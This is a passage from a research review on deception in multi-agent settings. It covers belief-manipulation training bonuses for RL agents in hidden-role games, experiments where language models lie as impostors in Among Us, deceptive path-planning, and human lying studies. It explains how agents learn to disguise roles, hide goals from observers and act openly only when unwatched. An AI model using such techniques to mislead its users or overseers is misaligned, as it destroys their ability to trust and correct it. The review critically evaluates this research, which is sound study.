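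The sender is often unsure what the receiver knows. If there is an even chance that the receiver knows about the general, the expected bonus for shooting is halfway between −1.27 and 0, or −0.64. Averaging the probabilities first would be a mistake. That would give red a probability of 0.275 and the other roles 0.05, with a bonus of −1.06, but this calculation applies when the receiver is itself unsure whether the sender has seen the general. A sender who confuses its own uncertainty with the receiver's will therefore be more cautious than necessary.

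### Little reason to pretend

Disguise has less effect on a receiver who has almost made up its mind. Suppose its credence in red is already 0.95, with the rest divided between green and blue in the same proportions as before. The effects of the same two actions are then much smaller:

| Receiver | Bonus for shooting | Bonus for green-looking action |
|---|---|---|
| Has a credence of 0.2 in red and knows about the general | −1.27 | +0.69 |
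| Has a credence of 0.2 in red and doesn't know about the general | 0 | +0.69 |
| Has a credence of 0.95 in red and knows about the general | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Doesn't see the action | 0 | 0 |

A red player can therefore go after the general openly if nobody is watching, or if everyone has already identified it and it has almost nothing left to lose by revealing its role.

This is quite similar to how a person might behave, but it holds more strictly when the receiver is certain than when the receiver is nearly certain. No number of green-looking moves will help against a certain receiver. If the receiver's credence in red is 0.95, however, three green-looking moves by the exposed player lower it to 0.26 and earn bonuses totaling 1.3. The first move earns little but makes the later ones worth more, which a learner that takes future rewards into account could discover.

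### The three assumptions

Aitchison and colleagues make three assumptions in deriving the model:

1. Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. Players know the policy of each role.
3. Players use theory of mind up to the second order and no further.

The first assumption need not be exactly true. Sane and colleagues note that their model uses Bayes' rule to approximate whatever inference the other players make. If the approximation is poor, though, the sender gets a bonus for changes of belief that don't happen. For example, the sender would still get bonuses if the receiver ignored its actions altogether.

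The second assumption is harder to accept, because an agent entering a new game would not know everyone's policies. Aitchison and colleagues relax it with what they call direct policy prediction. The sender learns to predict the action probabilities directly and puts these predictions into the formula, instead of working out *h*′ and then looking up what a known policy would do in that situation. It no longer needs to know the policies in advance, but it needs enough past games to learn how players of each role behave.

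Prediction also keeps part of the second assumption, because the formula uses the same probabilities for how players behave and how the receiver expects them to behave. A receiver who has out-of-date expectations, or who groups different situations together, will draw different conclusions from an action than the sender predicts.

The third assumption stops the chain of beliefs about beliefs at "what you think that I have seen". It is based on simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, in which a third order of theory of mind added little. Those simulations used competitive two-player games, so they are weaker evidence about a game in which several players must also find their allies. Even with this limit, the receiver can still allow for deception. If red players often pose as green and the receiver's expectations reflect this, it will treat green-looking actions as weak evidence without having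 to think about anyone's motives.

### Hiding and misleading

Aitchison and colleagues consider their method most similar to an earlier one in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018). In that method, an agent called Alice knows which goal is worth reaching, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice learns from her ordinary reward plus β times the amount of information her actions carry about the goal. She learns to hide the goal from a competitor when β is negative and to reveal it to a partner when β is positive.

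This information is the average, over goals, situations and actions, of

ln[π_*g*(*a* given *s*) / π_0(*a* given *s*)],

where π_*g* is Alice's policy for goal *g*, *s* is the situation, and π_0 is the average of her policies, weighted by how common each goal is. If Bob sees the same situation as Alice and his credences match the frequencies of the goals, the fraction is BBM's Bayes factor. BBM therefore applies to single actions a quantity that Strouse and colleagues apply as an average. The average can't be negative, for the same reason that a receiver who knows the sender's policy can't lose accuracy on average. The best that Alice can do is to reduce it to 0, at which point Bob can't guess the goal better than chance. She can hide her goal from him, but she can't mislead him on average.

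BBM can reward misleading actions because single bonuses may be positive, but the same limit applies to their average if the sender uses its true policy in the formula. A red player could try to escape the limit by always making the green-looking move, which earns a bonus of +0.69 while the formula still uses the old red policy. Once the formula uses the new policy, the probability of that move for a red player is 1, the average over roles is 0.38, and the bonus falls to −0.97. Training therefore pushes the sender to copy the mix of other roles that the receiver expects, which brings every bonus to 0. An average bonus above 0 indicates that the assumed policies differ from the real one.

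The method of Strouse and colleagues has the advantage that Alice needs no model of Bob and can train without him, because it doesn't matter how Bob reasons if her actions carry no information. BBM needs a model of the receiver, but that model lets the sender act openly when the receiver wouldn't understand what it saw. Strouse and colleagues also offer a version for observers who see only the states Alice passes through, not her actions. This matters for the claim that unobserved players have no reason to pretend, because a player may leave evidence of an unseen action, such as its position near a body.

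### Does the bonus reward deception?

The bonus −ln ρ equals the increase in the receiver's estimated inaccuracy under the logarithmic rule. A positive bonus therefore means the action is expected to mislead the receiver in the sense Fallis and Lewis proposed, at least when that rule measures accuracy. The Brier rule can occasionally give the opposite result.

The bonus doesn't require the receiver to end up with a false belief in the ordinary sense. Halving the receiver's credence in red earns a bonus of 0.69, whether the credence falls from 0.02 to 0.01 or from 0.6 to 0.3. The first change will rarely affect what the receiver does, because the receiver already thought the sender wasn't red, but the second may lead it to trust a sender it would have avoided. The traditional definition of deception would treat these cases differently, and so would any definition based on payoffs.

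The bonus also does not depend on whether anyone gains or loses. Fallis and Lewis require deception to benefit the sender, but counting the bonus as that benefit would be circular, since the designer gives it for misleading. The benefit therefore has to appear in the game reward. A sender trained with a large enough α might mislead everyone and still lose.

BBM works better when the sender only withholds evidence. In the war game of Ward and colleagues, when a weak player defends, the opponent's credence doesn't change, so the bonus is 0. If only weak players ever retreat, retreating would raise the opponent's credence in weakness from 0.1 to 1, giving a bonus of −2.30. The sender will therefore learn to prefer defending, since its bonus is 2.30 higher. Each bonus is measured against the receiver's prior, but a learner choosing between two actions compares their bonuses, which is much closer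 to Sobel's comparison with what the sender could have done instead.

It is less clear whether a BBM agent intends to deceive. It roughly meets Ward and colleagues' test for intention, because it would have no reason to adopt a disguise if the receiver's credence were going to fall by the same amount anyway. But their definition concerns the receiver's decision, and the bonus depends only on its credence. Thormann's definition of strategic deception requires the deceiver to represent the receiver's beliefs. BBM estimates those beliefs to calculate the bonus during training, but the resulting policy might simply have learned which actions earn reward. The Werewolf-playing agent in *MultiMind* is a clearer case, because during play it estimates how much each player suspects it and chooses what to say accordingly.

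BBM's biggest limitation as a guide to good play is that it always rewards changing beliefs in the same direction. A blue player given the bonus would earn it by looking red to its own allies. Even for a red player, the formula alone rewards confusing a fellow red player as much as confusing an enemy.

Sane and colleagues let the game reward determine the direction instead. Their agent learns to estimate its expected reward given its own observations and the other players' credences about its role. It then adjusts its policy towards actions that should lead to valuable credences several steps later. It can learn to conceal its role from enemies and reveal it to allies without being separately instructed to do either. Sane and colleagues also criticise BBM as myopic because it scores each change in belief separately. This seems only partly fair, since the scores add up over a game and a reinforcement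 learner can accept a penalty now for larger bonuses later.

Looking further ahead makes the agent more dependent on its estimates of what others think. Sane and colleagues prove a limit on how far the estimated credences can drift from those of an ideal Bayesian receiver. If the two sets of credences start out the same, their absolute differences add up to at most 2*k*ε after *k* actions, where ε is the largest error in the logarithm of any estimated action probability. If every estimated probability is within a factor of 1.1 of the correct one, the limit after five actions is 0.95, compared with a maximum possible total of 2. For an agent that mistakenly thinks the receiver is unaware of the general, ε is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the limit exceeds that maximum after one action and rules nothing out. When this agent shoots, it expects the receiver's credence in red to stay at 0.2, but that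 credence rises to 0.71.

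## Did artificial agents trained to manipulate beliefs succeed, and did it pay?

Aitchison and colleagues tested BBM in a game they built, Rescue the General. They concluded that the bonus made a red player better at deceiving others and better at the game. Their results only weakly support this, and other researchers later found in their own test that red won less often with the bonus than without it.

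### The experiment

Rescue the General has six players: one red, one green and four blue. The blue players try to rescue a general, the red player tries to kill him, and the green player has a separate goal. Roles are hidden and players see only what is near them, so a blue player cannot tell at first whether someone it meets is an ally.

Aitchison and colleagues trained agents in eight runs of 300 million interactions each. Red received the BBM bonus in four runs and only the game's own rewards in the other four. Half of the training games had one player missing. The researchers evaluated the agents using cross-play, in which agents from one run play against agents from another. This prevents a red player from doing well merely by exploiting the habits of the opponents it trained with.

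| | Red trained with the bonus | Red trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's average credence in the true roles | 0.617 ± 0.08 | 0.707 ± 0.07 |
| Red's average score, from −10 to 10 | −7.21 | −8.71 |

Green learned to deceive from ordinary rewards alone, so the bonus is not necessary for deception. Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, and it is less clear why, if disguise really raises red's score. One possible reason is that a disguise raises the score only many moves later, so a learner has to find the whole plan by chance before it gets any reward. BBM rewards each step of the disguise immediately.

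### Were the blue players misled?

According to Aitchison and colleagues, a blue player who had observed nothing would have an average credence of 0.659 in the true roles. Blue's average against a deceptive red player was lower, at 0.617, so they claim that red left blue worse informed than if blue had seen nothing. That would mean that red misled blue rather than just hiding evidence.

The ranges do not support such a precise claim. Blue's credence could be anywhere from 0.537 to 0.697 against deceptive agents and from 0.637 to 0.777 against the others. The ranges overlap, and both contain 0.659.

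The two kinds of run may really differ even though their ranges overlap, but the strength of the evidence depends on what the ranges measure. The difference of 0.09 is 1.7 times its standard error if the ranges are standard deviations across four runs, and 0.8 times if they are standard errors. With four runs on each side, the usual statistical test requires a ratio of about 2.4. The difference would pass that test only if the ranges were 95% confidence intervals that already allowed for the small number of runs.

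The baseline of 0.659 is also hard to derive from the line-up of players. A blue player who knows only the line-up and its own role should give each of the other five players a 0.6 probability of being blue, 0.2 of being red and 0.2 of being green. Three of the five are blue, one is red and one is green, so its average credence in their true roles is (3 × 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.44. Including its certainty about its own role raises the average to 0.53, which is still below 0.659.

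Those are arithmetic averages, but the experiment uses geometric averages of credences, calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back. A few very low credences pull a geometric average down much further than an arithmetic one. The uninformed player's geometric average is 0.39 for the other five players and 0.45 with itself included. Half of the training games have one player missing, but if that player is one of the other five, chosen at random, the averages that include the uninformed player rise only to 0.55 (arithmetic) and 0.47 (geometric) in those games. None of these averages is close to 0.659, which the paper states without deriving.

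The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. The negative logarithm of a geometric average is the average logarithmic inaccuracy, so the reported credences can be converted directly:

| Blue player's situation | Geometric average credence | Average inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen nothing, by a count of the line-up | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Has seen nothing, according to the paper | 0.659 | 0.42 |
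| Has watched a red player trained with the bonus | 0.617 | 0.48 |
| Has watched a red player trained without it | 0.707 | 0.35 |

If the count is right, blue still learned a good deal about who was who when red was trained to deceive, but the disguise reduced what blue learned by about 30%, from 0.44 to 0.31. Red would then have deceived blue in Sobel's sense, because blue would have been better informed if red had behaved differently. Red would not have misled blue on average by Fallis and Lewis's test, which compares the receiver's new beliefs with its prior.

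If 0.659 is right and blue did fall below it, the limit on average losses of accuracy implies that blue had the wrong expectations about red's behaviour or drew poor inferences from it. Either is plausible, because Aitchison and colleagues recorded the credences during training, while red's policy was still changing and blue was still learning to interpret it, so this kind of deception might disappear once red's policy stopped changing and blue had learned to interpret it.

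The averages differ only slightly, but the effect on beliefs about red may still be large. If the averages weight the five other players equally, and the whole fall from 0.707 to 0.617 came from beliefs about the one red player, blue's typical credence that this player was red fell by half.

### What red gained

With the bonus, red's average score rose by 1.5 points, from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale 20 points wide. If every game ended in either a full win or a full loss, that would mean red's win rate more than doubled, from 6% to 14%.

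It is uncertain whether red won those extra games because of what blue believed. The credences come from training and the scores from cross-play, so they describe different games. The bonus could also have helped red in other ways. For example, a red player that has learned not to shoot in front of witnesses may also avoid fights it would have lost. To show that deception produced the gain, an experiment would have to compare games in which red played the same way but blue's beliefs differed.

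### A second test with the opposite result

Sane and colleagues compared BBM with ordinary training in three games, and added their own method, which lets the game's rewards decide whether an agent should hide its role or reveal it. One game was Rescue the General. Another was a five-player version of Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage missions without three loyal players working out who they are. In the third, a player with a hidden selfish or altruistic role collects coins alongside three observers. The ranges in this table are standard errors:

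| Game and measure | Ordinary training | BBM | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the General, red's wins | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 20.5% ± 13.8 |
| Avalon, spies' wins | 34.3% ± 3.2 | 24.3% ± 9.8 | 55.7% ± 4.8 |
| Coin game, hidden-role player's return | −4.96 ± 0.15 | −5.31 ± 0.29 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |

BBM did worse than ordinary training in all three games, but each gap is only about as large as its standard error. In Avalon, the three runs with BBM won 44%, 15% and 14% of their games and the three without it won 34%, 29% and 40%, so the best run and the two worst all used BBM.

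Sane and colleagues attribute BBM's results to the agent being rewarded for concealment at every step, which they argue makes it so unnaturally cautious that observers easily see through it. They report wins and returns but not what the observers believed, so this explanation is untested. The caution might equally have fooled every observer but left red too little time to reach the general.

The two experiments also differ in ways that could reverse the result. Sane and colleagues trained for 150 million steps in Rescue the General, and both BBM and ordinary training collapsed before the end as the blue team came to dominate. They also tested agents against the opponents they had trained with, instead of using cross-play. A disguise might well work on strangers but fail against opponents who had all of training to learn it. With so few runs, though, chance could explain the disagreement just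 as well.

The strongest evidence that shaping beliefs can help an agent win comes from the new method in Avalon. In its best version, the agent separately estimated what each observer thought it could see. The three runs of this version won 49%, 53% and 65% of their games, all more than the best run without any shaping. The versions that used the agent's own view instead won between 36% and 42%. A spy also has an ally, so some of the gain may come from making its role clear to that ally, which would not be deception.

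Planning further ahead did not always help. In Rescue the General, the new method won about a fifth of its games when it planned one or three belief updates ahead, but only 6.6% when it planned five ahead. Sane and colleagues attribute the drop to errors accumulating in the estimated beliefs.

All these results depend on how good the opponents were. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical study, sets a stricter standard for games in which an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. The majority must choose the strategy that does best assuming the minority knows it and responds as damagingly as possible. The majority cannot choose its strategy after learning the minority's, because its members could then agree on a passphrase that the minority did not know and expose every impostor in the first round.

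Carminati and colleagues calculated exact solutions of this kind for Avalon with five and six players. They note that agents trained by reinforcement learning, including those of Aitchison and colleagues, have no such guarantee. So red's higher score shows that disguise helped against the particular blue players that training produced, who may have been easy to fool.

### Hiding a goal

Hiding a destination is simpler than hiding a role, and it makes it easier to see how a change in belief leads to a gain. Strouse and colleagues tested their penalty on informative actions in games where Bob tries to infer Alice's goal by watching her. In a competitive version, the first player to reach the right goal gets 1 point, and a player who goes to the wrong one loses 1 point.

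The penalty worked as intended. In two simple games, Bob earned less when Alice had learned to hide her goal and more when she had learned to reveal it. Bob's time per point varied greatly with the size and direction of the incentive, but Alice's hardly changed, so hiding her goal slowed her only slightly.

Strouse and colleagues judged success by Alice's and Bob's results and did not measure Bob's credences directly. In simple cases, the information in Alice's behaviour determines how well Bob can do. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and Bob gets a reward for naming the right one. If Alice's behaviour leaves him 90% sure, and he is right to be, he earns the reward 90% of the time. If her behaviour carries no information, he earns it half the time, so withholding information lowers his reward. The connection between information and reward is looser when there are more goals or when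 timing matters, and an observer with limited abilities might miss clues that Alice had failed to remove.

Research on deceptive path-planning instead measures how long a planner can keep an observer from identifying its destination. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) defines the last deceptive point of a route, after which the true destination is the most probable one. Routes can then be ranked by how much of the journey is complete at that point. The planner can hide the real destination (dissimulation) or suggest a false one (simulation).

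Suppose a walker on a city grid starts 10 blocks from a real destination and 10 blocks from a decoy, and the two are 8 blocks apart. The observer favours whichever destination would make the route so far less of a detour:

| Route | Length | Last deceptive point | What the observer believes until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the midpoint, then to the real destination | 10 blocks | After 6 blocks (60%) | Both are equally likely |
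| To the decoy, then back to the real destination | 18 blocks | After 14 blocks (78%) | The decoy is more likely |

The route through the midpoint hides the destination without adding distance, because it is one of the shortest routes. The route through the decoy misleads the observer for longer but adds 8 blocks. On both routes, the walker has 4 blocks left when the observer learns the true destination.

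Whether the detour is worth making depends on what the observer does. If the observer only wants to name the destination, the detour delays the correct answer by 8 blocks of walking. If the observer is a rival racing to the destination at the same speed, the detour could decide who arrives first. A rival who is unsure can wait at the midpoint and arrive at the same time as the walker, but one waiting at the decoy will be 4 blocks behind.

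In such models the observer is a formula that the planner knows. Successful deception therefore shows that the planner solved its problem, but not that it would fool a real observer. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler argue in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* that existing methods do not carry over to new problems because they assume the planner can see the whole environment and has a perfect model of it.

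### Language models playing *Among Us*

Language models playing hidden-role games get no separate bonus for changing other players' beliefs, but they can argue, accuse and lie in ordinary language. Several researchers have had them play text versions of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates who carry out tasks, and one or two are impostors who kill crewmates while pretending to be crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whether to eject someone.

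Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among us*, tested 18 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it. According to an online summary of the work, also called *Among Us*, success as an impostor was the proxy for skill at deception. But an impostor can succeed without deceiving anyone, for example by hiding until time runs out.

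Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured players' beliefs as well as their wins. In 8,718 games among 21 models, each player reported the probability it assigned to each other player being an impostor, once before a meeting and once just before the vote. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it between the two reports.

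When each model played against copies of itself, average efficacy was negative for every model, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Crewmates typically left a meeting more suspicious of the impostor than when they entered it. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving rather than by manipulating beliefs.

The negative averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A crewmate who reasons well and learns anything from a meeting should, on average, become more suspicious of the real impostor, even if the impostor lies skilfully. Mirakhor compares suspicion after the meeting with suspicion before it, so the impostor gets a negative score whenever the evidence against it outweighs the effect of its lies. A fairer test would compare the meeting with one where the other players gave the same evidence but the impostor said nothing.

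It is also doubtful that crewmates always knew much by the end. The next table gives the results for each size of game. Inaccuracy here is the average squared gap between a crewmate's credence that another player is an impostor and the truth. The last column gives the inaccuracy of a crewmate who simply had the same credence for everyone, equal to the share of impostors among the other players at the start:

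| Crewmates and impostors | Impostors' wins | Rise in suspicion of an impostor | Crewmates' inaccuracy | Inaccuracy of equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6.5% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 5 and 1 | 7.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 4 and 2 | 54.4% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 5 and 2 | 34.8% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Crewmates did clearly better against one impostor than they would have with equal credences, but no better against two, even though their suspicion of each impostor rose during meetings. Allowing for one crewmate having already died raises the figures in the last column slightly, but the results for crews facing two impostors remain about level with them.

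Mirakhor calls the decline in crewmates' accuracy modest and attributes the impostors' extra wins to two impostors covering for each other. But if this keeps the crew unsure who the impostors are, the impostors have succeeded at managing beliefs, and efficacy scores for individual impostors would not show it. The rules also help two impostors, because impostors win once they are as numerous as the surviving crewmates. Against four crewmates, two impostors need to eliminate only two, while a single impostor would need to eliminate three.

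Comparing models might show whether better deceivers win more often. Mirakhor describes the relation between efficacy and impostors' wins as essentially flat when models play themselves. But in the published figures for the 21 models, impostors whom the meetings exposed less tended to win more. The correlation between efficacy and wins is about 0.65, and it rises to 0.70 without the model that had the most impostor wins.

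This does not show that they won by deceiving, because the same model also plays the crewmates. If a model is bad at detecting impostors, its crewmates will raise their suspicion less and lose more often, which would produce the same correlation. The smallest Llama model won 60% of its games as impostor, but it was also the worst of the 21 models at detecting impostors.

Games between different models separate the two skills better. Mirakhor ran 6,798 of them with 20 models, and each pair played in both combinations of roles. Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their deceptive efficacy (0.22) and more strongly with a score that combines kills and survival (0.47). Two other rating methods gave similar results. This is better evidence that changing beliefs in meetings contributed little to winning. However, kills and survival would be related to winning in any case, because under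 the rules they are most of what an impostor needs to win.

The stated beliefs seem to have been reasonably trustworthy. In the games between different models, crewmates' credences differed from the actual frequencies by less than 0.02 on average, so about 70% of the players they gave a credence of 0.7 were impostors. For 11 models, Mirakhor also measured the probability each model gave to "yes" as its next word when asked whether a player was the impostor. The two methods agreed on who was the most suspicious, although the second gave less extreme credences.

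The simulator, however, gave both sides help that ordinary players do not have. It assigned the impostor an alibi after a kill and offered a choice of three lies before each meeting. It also rejected statements in which impostors gave themselves away, which raised the share of their statements containing a deceptive alibi from 18% to 55%. For the listeners, it compared players' claims about where they had been with its own records and alerted them when it detected a lie. Many impostors were therefore telling prepared lies to listeners who were alerted to detected lies, which could by itself explain why suspicion of these impostors usually rose.

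## Do people deceive and detect deception as Bayesian models predict?

Designers can program an artificial agent to predict how a receiver will update its beliefs, but researchers have to infer from people's choices whether people make such predictions. Many experiments therefore change what the receiver knows or expects and check whether senders adjust their messages to match. Senders usually do, but the evidence that receivers reason as carefully about senders is much weaker.

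### Speakers and listeners who simulate each other

The models in these experiments extend the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of cooperative conversation, which holds that listeners assume speakers are being helpful and so read more into a remark than its literal meaning. If someone says "I used some of your shampoo", the listener infers that there is some left, because a helpful speaker who had finished the bottle would have said so. Grice called such an inference an implicature.

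Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, describe this reasoning with two rules that refer to each other. For a hypothesis *h* about the facts and a message *x*:

P_sender(*x* given *h*) is proportional to P_receiver(*h* given *x*)^α

P_receiver(*h* given *x*) is proportional to P_sender(*x* given *h*) × P(*h*).

The exponent α represents the sender's goal. It is positive if the sender wants the receiver to find the truth, negative if the sender wants to hide it, and 0 if the sender picks messages at random. A receiver who is unsure of the sender's goal averages over the possible goals.

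Suppose the bottle is equally likely to be empty or partly full, and the speaker can say that she used "some" or "all" of it. "Some" is literally true either way, so a literal-minded listener who hears it has a credence of 1/2 in each possibility. If the bottle is empty, "all" would give this listener a credence of 1 in the truth, compared with 1/2 for "some", so a helpful speaker (α = 1) says "all" two-thirds of the time. If there is shampoo left, she can truthfully say only "some". A listener who knows this and hears "some" therefore has a credence of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4, that there is shampoo left.

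A deceiver who emptied the bottle can exploit this inference. By saying "some", she lowers the listener's credence in the truth from 1/2 to 1/4 without lying. With α = −1, she says "some" 80% of the time. But if the listener knows that she wants to hide the truth, "some" lowers the credence that the bottle is empty only to 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. Misleading implicatures therefore work mainly on trusting listeners.

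Repeating these calculations leads to a stable answer when both sides want the same thing, but when their interests conflict, the answers may cycle as each side tries to outguess the other. Modellers therefore have to limit how many rounds of this reasoning they assume people do.

### Lying about marbles

*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) tested a model of this kind on 212 students. Two players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten marbles in secret and reports how many are red, and the receiver accepts or rejects the report. If the receiver accepts, the sender gets a point for every red marble reported and the receiver gets a point for every blue one. If the receiver rejects a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, the receiver loses 5 points and the sender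 loses nothing.

Each student played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles, against a computer that they believed was a person. Their goal was to win by as many points as possible. If the receiver rejects a false report of *n* red marbles with probability *q*, the sender's expected lead over the receiver is

2*n*(1 − *q*) − 10.

When a receiver accepts a true report, the lead is 2*n* − 10. Suppose receivers reject 30% of reports of 7 and 70% of reports of 10, but never reject a report of 4. A sender who drew four red marbles should say 7, because 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 is more than 4. Saying 10 would be worse than telling the truth, because 10 × 0.3 is 3. A sender who drew five or more should not tell either lie.

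The receiver should reject a report of *n* if the probability that it is false is above 5/(5 + 2*n*), which is one-third for a report of 5 and one-fifth for a report of 10. The probability that a report is false depends on the proportion of red marbles in the box. Ten draws produce exactly seven red marbles about 20% of the time if 80% of the marbles are red, but less than 0.1% of the time if 20% are.

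Oey and colleagues favour a model in which each player simulates the other, assuming that opponents vary in how many steps ahead they think. They compared it with three simpler models of senders. In two of these, people dislike lying. One has everyone exaggerating only a little, and the other has some people never lying and the rest exaggerating a little. In the third model, senders want points but assume that receivers reject reports at random, so they tell the biggest lie they can. None of the three predicts that lies will depend on the mix of marbles in the box.

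Senders did lie more when the truth was worse for them. Each extra red marble lowered the odds of a lie by about a quarter when senders earned points for red, and raised them by about 16% in a version where senders earned points for blue. The mix of marbles also affected both the lies and the reports that receivers were most likely to accept:

| Red marbles in the box | Average false report after drawing 5 red (sender paid for red) | Average false report after drawing 5 red (sender paid for blue) | Most accepted report (sender paid for red) | Most accepted report (sender paid for blue) |
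|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

The three simpler models cannot explain why the numbers in false reports rise with the share of red marbles. But some of these reports made no strategic sense. When 20% of the marbles were red, senders who drew five red marbles and earned points for red gave false reports that averaged 4.80, and reporting less than the truth would lose them points. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including mistakes. Some senders may have forgotten how many they drew and guessed a number typical of the box.

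Receivers could also have produced these results without thinking about the sender. When senders earned points for red, receivers earned points for blue, so a receiver who just preferred reports worth more points would be wary of high numbers, as would one who distrusted the sender's motives. Receivers also adjusted only slightly to the box. The report they accepted most often moved by about two marbles, while the number an honest sender would typically draw moved from two to eight.

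In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver saw only some of the marbles, through a window, while the sender saw the whole box and knew what the receiver could see. The receiver's view accounted for about 12% of the variation in the size of lies, and the sender's own view for 0.3%. This is the best evidence in these experiments that liars model the beliefs of the people they lie to, because senders who disliked big lies or guessed a typical number would have relied on their own view. When asked, senders gave different estimates for their own view and the receiver's, which suggests they weren't just copying the mix in the window because it caught their eye.

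Liars outside a laboratory rarely know exactly what the other person has seen. In *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke propose that liars also allow for private information the listener may have. For example, someone who wants to claim falsely that a shop was closed has to consider whether the listener might know its opening hours.

### Misleading with the truth

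Many people would rather mislead than lie. In a preliminary study, Ransom and colleagues asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven awkward situations. In one, a man has won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he has gambled. The students told the full truth in 37% of their answers and chose a misleading truth, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", in another 37%. They changed the subject or said something else uninformative in 15%, and lied in 10%. The situations were imaginary, so people may lie more or less often in real life.

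Ransom and colleagues then ran a game that did not allow lying. A pirate and an explorer both see four treasure maps, but only the pirate knows which one is genuine. The pirate must give a hint by marking a few places that really hold treasure. A helpful hint fits only the genuine map, while an uninformative hint fits all four about equally well. A misleading hint closely resembles one of the false maps, but it may also rule out some of the others and so bring the explorer closer to the truth.

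In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate. They chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps, as the model predicts. They also learned how many of the pirate's crew of six were deceivers, and that the explorer knew this number too. An explorer who knows that five of the six are deceivers should be suspicious, which should make a misleading hint less attractive. But the number of deceivers did not clearly affect the pirates' choices.

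In the second experiment, Ransom and colleagues told 76 adults directly whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. They chose the misleading hint much more often when the explorer expected a teammate. It seems people can use information about a receiver's suspicions when they have it, but don't always work it out for themselves. An ideal Bayesian sender would have behaved the same way in both experiments.

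The pirates' choices do not show how many steps of reasoning they used. Ransom and colleagues simulated their recursive model for trusting, suspicious and untrusting receivers and found the same general pattern, but they did not fit it to individual choices. A rule such as "say as little as possible to someone who distrusts you" would produce much the same pattern. To follow even this rule, the sender must know whether the receiver is suspicious, so the sender still has to model the receiver's beliefs, though not in depth.

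Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019), in *Strategies of Deception*, tested misleading verbal implicatures. Their 103 participants described a winning card to a partner who had to pick it from two cards. The partner was a computer, though participants believed it was a person. Participants wanted the partner to pick the winning card in the cooperative version and the losing card in the two competitive versions. In one competitive version, the partner took descriptions at face value, while in the other it always picked the opposite card.

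Suppose the winning card shows only keys, some of them pink, and the losing card shows only pink objects, only some of them keys. "Some of the objects are keys" is true of both cards but suggests the losing one, so a participant should say it to the trusting partner. Against the contrary partner, the participant should double-bluff by describing the winning card.

Participants first played 18 practice rounds in which they could see how the partner reacted to literal descriptions. Only 38 of the 64 people in the competitive versions made the best choice at least half the time in these rounds. Franke and colleagues focused on these successful learners, who mostly chose the best description in the main game. The learners used numbers to mislead as reliably as they used literal falsehoods. They were generally less consistent with "some", but those who expected their partner to take it to mean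 "not all" used it about as reliably as the literal descriptions.

Rewards could explain part of this. A participant who noticed that describing the losing card kept winning could have kept doing it without considering what the partner was thinking. However, the practice rounds included no implicatures. To mislead with "some" in the main game, the participant had to expect the partner to infer something the words did not require, and a habit learned from literal descriptions would not produce that expectation.

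The double bluff is less convincing as evidence of deep reasoning. Successful learners chose the best description slightly more often against the contrary partner than against the trusting one, although the double bluff needs an extra step of thought. Franke and colleagues suggest that this step is hard to work out but easy to repeat, since the sender just describes the winning card. But these participants may simply have been reverting to honest description. Franke and colleagues reject this explanation because participants facing the trusting partner had learned to mislead, but those were different people.

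### Crumbs on the kitchen floor

In Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, the evidence is physical. One of two flatmates takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back to their room. A naive detective assumes that people take short routes and suspects whoever would have walked past the crumbs. A thief who anticipates this can take a detour so that the crumbs point to the other flatmate. In the model, the thief chooses a route with a low value of

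*w* × length + (1 − *w*) × probability of accusation,

where *w* is the weight on keeping the route short. A more sophisticated detective reasons about thieves who plan in this way.

A hundred people drew routes for the flatmates, half to fetch a snack innocently and half to steal one without leaving obvious evidence. Both groups took similar routes to the fridge, but the thieves' return routes were longer by about 2.2 floor tiles. The model predicted a larger increase, of 4.5 tiles, but still matched people's routes better than a model that chose routes at random or GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. Neither comparison tested a simple rule, such as wandering around before going home, which might also explain many of the thieves' routes.

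Another hundred people played the detective. They saw where the crumbs had fallen and judged which flatmate was guilty on a scale from −50 to 50, where 0 meant complete uncertainty. Those who knew that the culprit was trying to avoid suspicion gave answers about ten points closer to 0. The recursive model predicts this, because crumbs are weaker evidence if a thief might have dropped them in a misleading place.

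Simpler models predicted the judgments just as well. The next table gives each model's score on a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better:

| Model of the detective | Culprit not hiding | Culprit avoiding suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates how suspects plan | 206 | 203 |
| Assumes suspects walk at random | 201 | 203 |
| Uses only distances between suspects, fridge and crumbs | 207 | 185 |

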